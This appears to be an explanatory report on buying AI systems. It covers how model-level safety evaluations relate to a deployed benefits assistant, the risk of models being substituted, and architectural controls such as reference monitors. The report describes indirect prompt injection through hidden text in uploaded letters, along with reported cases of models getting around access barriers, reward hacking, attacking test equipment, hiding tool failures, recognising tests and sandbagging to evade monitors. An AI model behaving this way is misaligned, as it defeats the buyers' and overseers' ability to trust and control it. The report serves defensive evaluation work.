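# Buying AI systems: model safety evaluations and evidence about the system in use

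## What does a buyer of an AI system buy, and what can count as evidence about it?

AI procurement is the process by which a government body, company or other organisation chooses, contracts for and starts using a product that relies on artificial intelligence. Most such products are built around a model, which is a trained network that turns inputs, such as a question or a document, into outputs, such as a reply. The large companies that train models, known as developers, publish safety evaluations, which test the models for dangerous abilities, harmful answers and other faults. Buyers often see the results as part of a sales offer, but they seldom use a model on its own. They buy an AI system, which includes the model and its instructions, data sources, tools, permissions, filters and interface. Their own staff then configure, use and supervise that system. The public encounters the result,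 which is called the deployed system.

Suppose a benefits agency handles 40,000 cases a month and buys an assistant that reads case files, drafts letters to claimants and can suspend a payment. The supplier, the company that holds the contract with the agency, builds its product on a model that another company trained. If the assistant wrongly suspended a payment in one in every thousand cases, 40 claimants would lose income each month.

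The agency has to answer three questions before it uses the assistant on live cases. The first is what the assistant can do, including under what conditions a suspension goes through and how many could go through in an hour. The second is what it cannot do, including whether anything prevents a suspension that no caseworker has approved or stops the assistant from reading files it doesn't need. The third is who can stop the assistant and how, both during and outside office hours.

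### The layers of the system

What a buyer buys, and what can count as evidence about it, depends on more than the model. The damage a model's weakness can do also depends on the system around the model. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI), follows one weakness through several products. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact. A customer-service chatbot with the same weakness may invent a refund policy, and a more autonomous one may process the wrong refund.

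The benefits assistant has eight layers. Four parties can control them: the developer, the host (the company whose computers run the model), the integrator (the company that assembles the product, here the supplier) and the buyer. The division of control below is typical, but contracts vary, so a buyer has reason to ask who controls each layer.

| Layer | In the benefits assistant | Who can change it |
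|---|---|---|
| Model | The network that produces the text of letters and the commands to other software | Developer; the host may choose which version it serves |
| Instructions | Standing text that sets the assistant's role and limits | Supplier; the agency may add its own |
| Retrieved data | Case files, benefit rules and earlier letters that software fetches for each request | Agency for the content; supplier for the search software |
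| Tools | Connections to the letter system and the payment system | Supplier for the connection; agency for the payment system |
| Permissions | Rights to open files, change records and suspend payments | Agency, if it issues the accounts |
| Filters | Checks on what goes into the model and what comes out | Developer, host and supplier, each with its own |
| Interface | The screen on which caseworkers read, correct and approve | Supplier |
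| Staff | Caseworkers, supervisors and technicians | Agency; the supplier has operators of its own |

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has a similar list and adds logging, the record of what the system did. It also distinguishes two properties that buyers easily confuse. An agent's action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools. Its autonomy is the degree to which it chooses its own steps, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. A payment tool with the right to change records puts suspension inside the assistant's action-space, and requiring a caseworker to approve each suspension lowers its autonomy. The benefits agency's own technicians can reduce the action-space by withdrawing the right to change payment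 records, but a change to the core instructions, which affect autonomy, has to go through the supplier.

### The supply chain behind the supplier

The agency signs with one company, which depends on others. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) traced such dependencies by automated search in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started from 36 large model providers and used over 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations, from chip manufacturers and cloud companies to application builders and users. The map is densest around the large model providers, and public documents leave out private deals. An agency that wants to know which companies handle its case files therefore has to ask its supplier.

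The AI systems on the market are built on a small number of models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through tools with limited human involvement, as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all of them relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. An agency comparing five bids may well be looking at five systems built on one or two models. The model developer's safety evaluation would then be much the same in every bid and could not help the agency choose between them.

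*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation that uses AI may be unaware of risks in it. Companies further up the supply chain may withhold what they know, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may arise from the way several companies' components interact, and so appear only once the system is in use. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) likewise warns that the risks from individual suppliers can combine in ways that are hard to deduce. A contract can oblige a company to disclose what it knows, but the agency needs a test of the assembled system to find faults that no company has noticed.

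The supplier is in a similar position towards the developer. The EU's AI Act separates the roles of model provider, system provider and deployer, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that system providers depend on upstream assurances about how the model behaves. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, accepts the same limit in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum on the accuracy and political neutrality of language models. Sources closer to the developer generally have more information, and what a reseller or integrator can offer depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

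One practical remedy is a list naming the company that controls each layer of the system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal register of this kind, so that liability for a failure could fall on whoever controls the layer where it occurred. Even without a register, the benefits agency can ask every bidder for the list, and it is useful for the agency to know which bidders cannot complete it.

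### The stages of a purchase

Procurement guides divide the process differently. The IEEE 3119 standard, as described in IEEE SA's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement*, has six processes, from problem definition to contract monitoring, and separates vendor evaluation from product evaluation. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) continues to contract closeout. It is convenient to divide the benefits agency's process into eight stages: need, solicitation, bid evaluation, award, acceptance, operation, renewal and exit.

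The agency supplies the evidence about need. *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, from TAIRC, a research group on AI documentation, recommends that the buyer write the first file in the record, describing the exact task, the people it affects, the present process, and the decisions that must stay with officials. The benefits agency's file should include the rate at which caseworkers now suspend payments by mistake, because without it nobody can later tell whether the assistant does better or worse.

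The agency lists the documents it expects and the tests it intends to run in the solicitation, which is the published request for bids. OMB tells federal agencies to announce documentation requirements in the solicitation if the use may be "high-impact". This category includes uses where AI output is the main basis for decisions on access to government benefits.

When bids arrive, the agency can ask about known failure modes and earlier deployments, and it can try the products. OMB directs agencies to test proposed systems as far as practicable and to seek demonstrations that closely resemble the real operating environment, including the agency's own networks. The amount of evidence available varies with how the agency buys. *Tips for evaluating AI proposals*, from the Open Contracting Partnership, which works on public procurement, lists many criteria for an open competition. For small purchases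 and framework agreements, under which a buyer orders from suppliers already chosen, it recommends only essential checks of compliance and security papers, service levels and costs. This shorter list makes sense for a tool that summarises public reports, but it is a poor fit for the benefits assistant, which can suspend a payment however the agency buys it.

The award turns the agency's requests into contractual rights, so the contract needs terms that let the agency examine the system later. OMB requires contracts to let agencies monitor performance and risk regularly, and requires vendors to provide the access and time needed for an independent evaluation.

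At acceptance, the agency decides whether to take delivery. It can require the system to pass an acceptance test before it accepts or pays for it, and can run that test on the assistant as configured for its own case files and a copy of its payment system. This is often the first chance a buyer has to get deployment evidence, which is evidence about the deployed system, or a faithful copy of it, under the buyer's own conditions. Earlier evidence was about a model, a demonstration or another customer's system.

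Once the system is in use, evidence about it comes from logs, complaints, incident reports and repeated tests. Logs can show how often caseworkers reject or change what the assistant proposes, and IMDA cautions that a very low rate may mean people are approving proposals without checking them. The agency also needs a contract that requires the supplier to send a change notice when the system or its model changes, because old test results may no longer apply to the new version.

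At renewal, the agency can decide again with better information than it had at the start, if it has kept that information. TAIRC cites an April 2026 review by the US Government Accountability Office of 13 AI acquisitions at four federal agencies, which found that none of the agencies was yet collecting lessons learned systematically. At exit, the agency should see a trial export of its data in a format it can use and confirm that the supplier's accounts can no longer access the payment system.

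### Model cards, system cards and evaluation reports

Most offers include a model card, a system card and an evaluation report, and readers confuse them because their contents overlap. TAIRC's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* distinguishes them by what each describes. A model card describes a model and gives its version, intended uses, test results and known limitations. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. A system card describes an assembled system, with its components, safeguards and conditions of use. An evaluation report describes one inquiry and gives the question, exactly what was tested, the method, the results and the uncertainty.

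Developers use the term "system card" inconsistently. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 covered a product in which a router sent each request to a faster model or a reasoning model, with smaller models in reserve, but its main evaluations tested particular models within that product. Anthropic uses the term for documents about a model's capabilities, its safety tests and the decision to release it. Even a thorough system card from the developer could mislead the benefits agency, because it describes the developer's system and not the supplier's assistant, which has its own instructions and a connection to the payment system. Few suppliers publish a card for their own systems. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 products they studied.

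Standard headings in a document may have nothing written under them. A 2024 study by Liang and colleagues, cited by TAIRC, examined 32,111 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were among those most often left empty. Evaluation reports have gaps too. TAIRC gives the example of a model that "achieved 82 percent accuracy", which means little unless the reader knows the model version, the system's configuration, the test data and the scoring method.

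The package often includes security certificates. These cover whether the company protects data and controls access, not whether the system's output is correct, so a system with a perfect certificate can still draft a wrong letter.

The agency still lacks a document that ties the general papers to its own purchase. TAIRC calls for a dated configuration record naming the model version, the host, the instructions, the sources of data, the tools and every intermediary able to alter the output. OMB's December memorandum shows how easily buyers can miss this information. Its minimum request covers an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, user guides and a channel for feedback. It makes requesting details of the filters, instructions and further training that an intermediary has added optional, although these additions are much of the supplier's own work in a product like the benefits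 assistant.

### Who produced the evidence

Evidence also differs in how independent its author is of the sale. The least independent kind is self-attestation, in which the supplier declares that it meets a requirement. This is inexpensive but weak evidence, although a false declaration in a contract may give the buyer a remedy. Hickok (2026) criticised OMB's December memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves.

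A supplier's test is better evidence because there is a method to inspect. It is much stronger if an outsider can repeat it, and OMB asks that vendors' own test results be detailed enough for somebody else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. Independent assessment, by a body that neither sells nor built the system, comes next, but it is scarce. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for three of the 30 agents, all from companies that train their own models. The buyer's own test is the most independent of the seller. OMB specifies that agencies use test data they have defined themselves, as similar as possible to what the system will meet in use, and that the vendor should have no access to it. A supplier who has seen the test cases can tune the product to them.

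This ranking reflects only conflicts of interest, and TAIRC rightly says that independence does not fix a badly designed test. An agency can choose unrepresentative cases or the wrong measure, and its project team may want the purchase to succeed as much as the supplier does. An independent laboratory may have tested the wrong thing. A supplier's repeatable test on a copy of the agency's payment system is better evidence of whether the assistant will suspend payments it should leave alone than an independent report on the model alone.

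## What does a safety evaluation of a model show about the system a buyer will use?

The most detailed safety evidence in a bid package is often a model-level evaluation, which tests a model outside any particular buyer's system. The benefits agency could not repeat most of this testing. Some of the results apply directly to its assistant, while others describe conditions that will never arise in the assistant's use.

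### How developers test models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains examples of the main methods. OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, which the company described as the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, which testers use to compare models. HealthBench, one of the benchmarks on the card, scores answers to health questions against lists of criteria. OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, because a long answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks measure how often the model stays within the company's safety policies in conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use.

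Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) write in *The Law of Evaluation* that benchmarks are popular because they are standardised, scalable and reproducible. They also point out that scores can lose their meaning. A model may have seen the test questions in training, or all the leading models may score close to the maximum, so that the test no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI retired two of its older security tests because recent models were scoring close to the maximum.

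In red-teaming, people or programs attack a model to find inputs that make it fail. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* lists misleading instructions, role-playing and repeated questioning among the usual techniques. OpenAI had other models write prompts meant to extract harmful help from Astra. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra could not do well on them merely because it had been trained against the same attacker. In a harder version, the attackers could read each answer and adjust their approach. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts.

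Dangerous-capability tests are meant to find out whether a model could give serious help with something like a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. Developers compare the results with thresholds they set in advance. OpenAI places a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this level.

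Testers want to know the most a model can do, so they may remove obstacles that a customer would meet. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a test of covert influence campaigns, run on a variant of the model with reduced safety training. Some tests also need rare expertise. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a description of an exercise in which Anthropic had teams, some of them expert in viruses that infect bacteria, use Claude Mythos 5.2 on research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

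Other tests measure what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to do harm. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces, let them run into a barrier such as an access-denied error, and recorded whether they looked for a way around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, did so in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra did so in 19%. OpenAI notes that most of the situations were low-stakes and that it ran the test without the outside controls that might have stopped the model. The result still matters to the benefits agency because its assistant will meet such a barrier whenever it requests a file it is not allowed to open.

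### From the test to the agency's cases

All these results are averages over the inputs that the testers chose. Let x be an input, p_test(x) the share of the test that consists of x, and f_test(x) the chance that the model fails on it. The test then estimates this sum over all inputs:

R_test = Σ p_test(x) · f_test(x)

The agency needs the same sum for its own use of the assistant:

R_use = Σ p_use(x) · f_use(x)

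The difference between them splits into two parts:

R_use − R_test = Σ (p_use(x) − p_test(x)) · f_test(x) + Σ p_use(x) · (f_use(x) − f_test(x))

The first part comes from a different mix of inputs, and the second from a different chance of failure on the same input. In an example with invented figures, the agency has two kinds of cases, and a failure is a wrong recommendation to suspend a payment.

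| Case file | Share in test | Share at agency | Failure rate in test | Failure rate at agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records agree | 90% | 70% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Records conflict | 10% | 30% | 2% | 3% |

The test gives an overall failure rate of 0.29%, which would mean 116 failures in the agency's 40,000 monthly cases. The agency's own mix of cases would raise the rate to 0.67%, or 268 failures, even if the assistant handled each kind of file as the model did in the test. The assistant's higher failure rate on conflicting records brings the total to 388. A supplier could therefore quote the 0.29% correctly, and the agency would still see more than three times as many errors as it expected.

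An input that never occurs in the test adds nothing to R_test, however often the assistant fails on it. If the test had contained no conflicting records, the agency would have had no failure rate for them and could not have corrected the figure by reweighting. The formula also counts every failure equally. A clumsy sentence in a letter is much less serious than a stopped payment, so the agency needs a separate sum for each kind of failure.

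A system can also perform better in use than in testing. Developers often pick hard inputs for their tests, and OpenAI warns that the error rates on its Production Benchmarks do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's factuality test uses conversations in which users had already reported an error. The choice of test can affect a score more than the choice of model. Astra scored 95.5, 58.3 and 36.6 out of 100 on different versions of HealthBench, and a bidder could accurately quote any of these scores. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was at most 3.5 points on any version.

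### Another version of the model

The agency may receive a different model from the one behind the published score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines how this can happen on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. The study used data on about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Some providers could test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the period before it released Llama 4. The version on the public ranking was also not guaranteed to match the one customers could use.

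Publishing the best of several results raises the score even if the variants are equally good, because the highest of several noisy measurements is on average higher than a single one. Singh and colleagues tested this on the live Chatbot Arena site. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points or more, so the gap between the identical entries is what chance would produce. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same ranking and had complained to its organisers. Their criticism of the site's policies should therefore be treated with caution, but the results for the identical entries don't depend on their motives.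 Chatbot Arena ranks models by popularity, not safety, but a developer could select a safety result in the same way.

Outside evaluators can also receive a different version of a model from the one released. thezvi reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, received an early version of an Anthropic model that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

The model that answers a buyer's requests can also differ from the one evaluated. Most customers reach a model through an API, a connection over which their software sends requests to the provider's computers and receives text. They cannot see which model produced the text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could exploit this by substituting a cheaper model for some or all requests.

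Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for such substitution among unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models at lower prices or in countries where the developers don't sell them. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers and audited three, testing eight models on each. They mainly used fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to a set of crafted questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations of service and model failed. An endpoint sold as GPT-5, for example, gave answers that most resembled those of a small open model. In a trial with known models, the method was right 96% of the time, so a few of the 11 failures may be false alarms, but not most.

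Performance sometimes dropped a lot. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly on a medical exam benchmark through Google's own service and about 37% through the three resellers. The fingerprints for this model matched, so something other than a substitution may have caused the drop. A benchmark can also miss a substitution. The small model that apparently replaced GPT-4o mini at one reseller scored within two points of it on a set of science questions and fell well behind only on competition mathematics.

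Zhang and colleagues excluded official channels and the large cloud services, so their failure rate is not evidence about a public agency that buys through these. But honest hosts also change how a model behaves, and they seldom document the changes. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, covers hosts of two open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The company classified 36 endpoints and set ten apart because they served a heavily compressed version of the model, added their own instructions or did not apply the customer's setting for randomness.

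*API-TAIL* also describes a check that cost less than 16 US cents in API charges for an audit of 200 requests. The auditor runs the advertised model on its own computers, measures how unlikely each of the host's answers would be if that model had written it, corrects for the host's general settings, and counts the answers that still look unusual. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trial settings, but in one setting it never did. The auditor needs a copy of the model, so the check can't be used on closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. For those models, the agency can run its own fixed set of cases at intervals and compare the results, but it largely depends on the supplier to tell it which version it is using.

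### Instructions, further training and tools

The supplier can also alter the failure rate without changing the model. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsers and sales software, giving them ambiguous tasks that could always be completed safely. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of standing instructions on when the model should stop and ask for the user's approval. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate of harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of data leaks did not improve.

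OpenAI gives its users the policy by default, but the supplier of the benefits agency's assistant writes its own instructions and may have left the policy out or contradicted it. Leaving it out could make unauthorised transactions about five times as frequent with a model like GPT-5.6 Sol. The published results do not cover the supplier's wording.

Suppliers sometimes fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of their own. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. When they raised the share of this data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a benchmark that closely tracks the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. A supplier might likewise train a model on thousands of benefit letters and show a large improvement on letters. Those results would not show how the training had affected the model's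 handling of suspensions or malicious requests, and neither would the developer's tests, which were run before the change.

Tools bring in new kinds of input, such as search results and error messages. Singapore AISI lists the risk that a tool returns malformed output or stops working. In a simple test of this, OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally require a search while the search tool was unavailable. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to fail to mention the problem. The equivalent at the benefits agency would be an assistant that cannot reach the payment record and drafts the letter without saying so.

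Filters usually make a product safer than the model alone. OpenAI tested harmful requests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so attackers may succeed less often against its products than against the bare model. But safeguards vary by product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms, and only Fable has the additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. An agency that sees a result for either name should ask which form its supplier uses and which filters the supplier has added or removed.

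### Users, attackers and the passage of time

Testers usually write clear, complete questions, but a caseworker with a queue of files may type half a sentence, leave out a date that matters, or ask three things at once. Ho and colleagues say one of the main limits of benchmarks is that they score fixed outputs and so leave out how people interact with a system. Business Standard reports that Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. A model may respond properly to a first request but give harmful help later in the conversation, after the user has gradually changed the context.

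For the agency, a failure is a wrong suspension, which depends on the caseworker's decision as well as the assistant's proposal. A careful caseworker catches some errors, which makes f_use lower than the model's own failure rate. A hurried one may approve a wrong proposal that he would never have made himself. A test of the model alone cannot show which effect is larger. Asking users is a poor substitute for measuring this, because a tool can be indispensable to its users and still produce weak work. In Anthropic's biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished in the 16 hours available without the model, yet no report had so far scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

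Attackers choose their inputs, so a system's average result on ordinary inputs doesn't measure the risk of an attack. The main danger for the benefits assistant is indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the AI system in material it will read. A claimant could upload a medical letter that contains an instruction, in invisible text, to mark the claim as approved.

The Astra card has two results on this kind of attack. In OpenAI's automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, used 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. This was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the same independent chance s of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − s)^n. On that assumption,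 8.5% over 15 attempts corresponds to about 0.6% per attempt, which is compatible with OpenAI's result. A supplier will prefer to quote the 99.79%, but a fraudster can upload as many letters as he likes, so the agency should ask for the result over repeated attempts.

Even an accurate result becomes less relevant over time, a process known as drift. If the benefit rules change in April, the agency will have new kinds of cases in May, and some answers that were correct in the test will be wrong. Singapore AISI adds that a system's behaviour may shift as its connections to other software and its users' habits change. The developer makes changes too, and OpenAI says it continues to monitor its models after launch and adjusts their safeguards. The documents also need dates. OpenAI made six entries in the Astra card's change log within four weeks of publication. One corrected health scores after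 OpenAI found a misconfiguration in its tests, so a bidder who attached the first version would have given the agency wrong figures.

### Models that recognise a test

The causes described so far would matter less if the agency could make its test more like its daily work. But a model that can detect when it is being tested may behave differently during the test, even on exactly the same input. In the formula, f_test and f_use could then differ even if p_test and p_use were identical.

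OpenAI calls it metagaming when a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples from Astra at high reasoning effort. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more of these signs than Astra.

A model may notice that it is in a test and still behave as it would have anyway, so the 41.1% is not a rate of deception. A model could also recognise a test without adding to the count, because OpenAI measures metagaming only where it appears in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade monitors, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. This does not show that Astra does so of its own accord, but it does mean that a developer would have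 trouble detecting such behaviour if it occurred.

Perfect scores therefore need careful reading. After its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test in which models worked on extremely hard hacking exercises and could cheat by attacking a planted part of the test equipment. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of cases, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI cautions that this is limited evidence about other tasks, since the test involved only two planted services and unusual conditions. The result is good evidence that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to cheat in this way, but much weaker evidence that it would stay within the limits of a payment system.

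One response is to test with material from real work, which should be harder to distinguish from actual use. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks from its own employees' coding work. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about its internal use, because its customers' work differs from that of its engineers. The benefits agency, whose work differs far more, would have to build a similar test from its own past cases and keep checking the assistant's decisions on live cases.

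### How far a buyer can rely on model-level results

An agency buying a benefits system still has good reasons to rely on the developer's results. Developers and specialist laboratories can run thousands of attacks and recruit experts whom the agency could not find or afford. They also test different models on the same tasks. The agency's own test would be closer to its needs, but the results would be harder to compare with anyone else's. Singapore AISI, which favours system tests, acknowledges that their results are difficult to compare across deployments.

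Comparing models on the same test is most useful when their results differ widely. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives results from Gray Swan's public tracker of risks in leading models. One test measured reward hacking, in which a model obtains a high score without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In a test of 15 indirect prompt injection attacks, the chance of a successful attack was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for a model from Nvidia.

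A document-reading assistant built on a model that attackers can nearly always redirect would need very effective safeguards to be safe. The agency could reasonably reject a bid that uses such a model, or demand strong evidence about the safeguards, before paying for a trial. The gap between 0.8% and 4.1% is a much weaker reason to choose one model over another. It could reflect the choice of scenarios, and OpenAI's later model also shows more signs of recognising tests. Google's models did very well on one of Gray Swan's tests and badly on another, so the agency should look at the risk that matters for its own purpose and ignore any overall ranking.

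Model-level results are also stronger evidence when they show that a model can do something than when they show no sign of the ability. Once OpenAI has established that Astra can break into well-defended systems if it has the right tools, every buyer has to assume that the ability is present and ask what keeps it from being used. A negative result applies only to the version, tools and effort that the testers used, and a better-equipped system may do more. The agency has little choice but to rely on the developer and outside experts for evidence about severe capabilities. It does not need to repeat a biological weapons test to buy an assistant that writes letters, but it should find out whether the safeguards that the developer adopted because of such tests still apply in the supplier's product.

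A larger test gives a more precise estimate of R_test but does not bring R_test closer to R_use. The agency would learn more about wrongful suspensions from running a few hundred of its own difficult case files through the assembled assistant than from a million well-chosen questions about health.

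## What is the difference between a behavioural and an architectural safety claim?

A behavioural claim is about what a system does or refrains from doing, and people support it by observing the system. An architectural claim is that the system's construction prevents or permits something, and people support it by inspecting and testing that construction. A test on the agency's own files shows what the assistant did with those files, but the agency also needs to know what could happen with a file that nobody thought to include. For some harms, inspecting the system's construction gives a better answer than any test of the model.

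### Two claims about one assistant

Suppose Bidder A tells the benefits agency that its assistant does not suspend payments without approval. Bidder B says that its assistant's account has no permission to suspend payments. The assistant can only draft a suspension, which a caseworker carries out from their own account. The two claims sound alike, but the agency would check them in different ways.

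To check Bidder A's behavioural claim, the agency would run the assistant on many cases, including some with missing approvals and some with hidden instructions. It would then compare the payment system's record of suspensions with the record of approvals. Each case without an unapproved suspension adds a little support for the claim, as long as the test cases resemble real ones, but no number of them can show that the failure rate is zero. A single suspension without approval refutes the claim as Bidder A worded it.

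The agency can check Bidder B's architectural claim without running the model. A technician looks up the account's rights in the payment system, logs in with the assistant's credentials and tries to suspend a test payment, which the system should refuse. The technician also looks for other routes, such as a second account, a shared password or a nightly file of changes that the payment system accepts from anyone. Any such route refutes the claim, even if the assistant has never used it. A year without an unapproved suspension would be poor support for the claim, because the assistant may have had the right to suspend payments and not used it.

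When a supplier says that its system "cannot" do something, the agency can ask what would happen if the model issued the command anyway. The claim is behavioural if the supplier replies that the model would never do so, and architectural if the supplier can name another component that would refuse the command. *From Craft to Constitution* (2025) makes a similar distinction between properties of the model, which concern the quality of its reasoning, and guarantees from the software that runs it.

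Buyers can easily overvalue Bidder B's claim. In the earlier example with invented figures, the assistant made 388 wrong recommendations a month. If it lost its permission to suspend payments, it would still make all 388, and the only change would be that a person carried out each suspension.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has a long-established standard for judging architectural claims. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The Air Force had to assume that a user with every right to be on the system might write a program to steal secrets from it. Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that does the checking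 has to meet three requirements:

- nobody can tamper with it
- the system always invokes it
- it is small enough for analysts to test completely

An agency can treat the model like the malicious user and assume that it may issue any command, whether by mistake or because of hidden text. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) applies the reference monitor to AI agents in much this way. In Bidder B's product, the payment system's permission check serves as the monitor.

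Anderson used the requirements to show what was wrong with a Honeywell computer then in use. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while doing work for a user. The system therefore didn't always invoke the check. The whole operating system couldn't serve as the check either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. Testers had also broken into it several times.

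Anderson had little faith in such break-in exercises as proof of security, because their results depend on the team's skill and a failed attack leaves the system's security unknown. That is a little harsh, since a failed attack by a skilled team is some evidence of security, but it can't establish that a successful attack is impossible.

The reference monitor also has limits, which Anderson acknowledged. It assumes that the system correctly identifies every user, that the equipment works, and that somebody protects the building and the communication lines. A thief with a caseworker's password could suspend payments in Bidder B's product without breaking any of the payment system's rules.

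Few commercial products would meet Anderson's requirement on size. The agency cannot verify every line of its payment system, but it has seen the same permission check restrain its human staff for years. Although this evidence falls short of Anderson's standard, it is still a better basis for confidence than a model's good conduct, because the check applies a fixed rule and does not take the claimants' letters as input.

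### Controls that are hard to classify

Many controls combine a fixed mechanism with somebody's or something's judgement. The table applies Anderson's requirements to five that suppliers often mention.

| Control | Always invoked? | Safe from tampering? | Small enough to verify? | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | No, the model may fail to apply it | No, hidden text can compete with it | No | Behavioural |
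| Filter that is itself a model | Yes, if everything passes through it | Partly, since attackers can write text to mislead it | No | Architectural for its position, behavioural for its verdicts |
| Human approval step | Yes, if the payment system demands it | Yes, if the assistant cannot supply the approval | The check is, the caseworker's judgement isn't | Architectural for the check, behavioural for the decision |
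| Sandbox | Yes, if no route leads around it | Yes, if the assistant cannot change the settings | Sometimes | Architectural |
| Read-only account | Yes, if the assistant has no other account | Yes, if the assistant cannot change its own rights | The rule is, the software behind it may not be | Architectural |

An instruction in the prompt is a behavioural control, however firmly the supplier words it. *Parallax* (2026) compares such language-level controls to a security policy that the operating system doesn't enforce, which works against accidents but not against determined attackers. Instructions are still useful, and OpenAI's confirmation policy made GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions much rarer. But some still went through, which would be unacceptable in a permission check.

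A filter that is itself a model has the same weakness. The supplier may be able to prove that every command passes through it, but not that it will recognise every bad one. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that a filter that detects 99% of attacks is useless for security, because the attacker's job is to find the other 1%. This argument doesn't apply to ordinary mistakes, which aren't designed to get past the filter, so one that caught 99% of wrong dates would be very useful to the agency.

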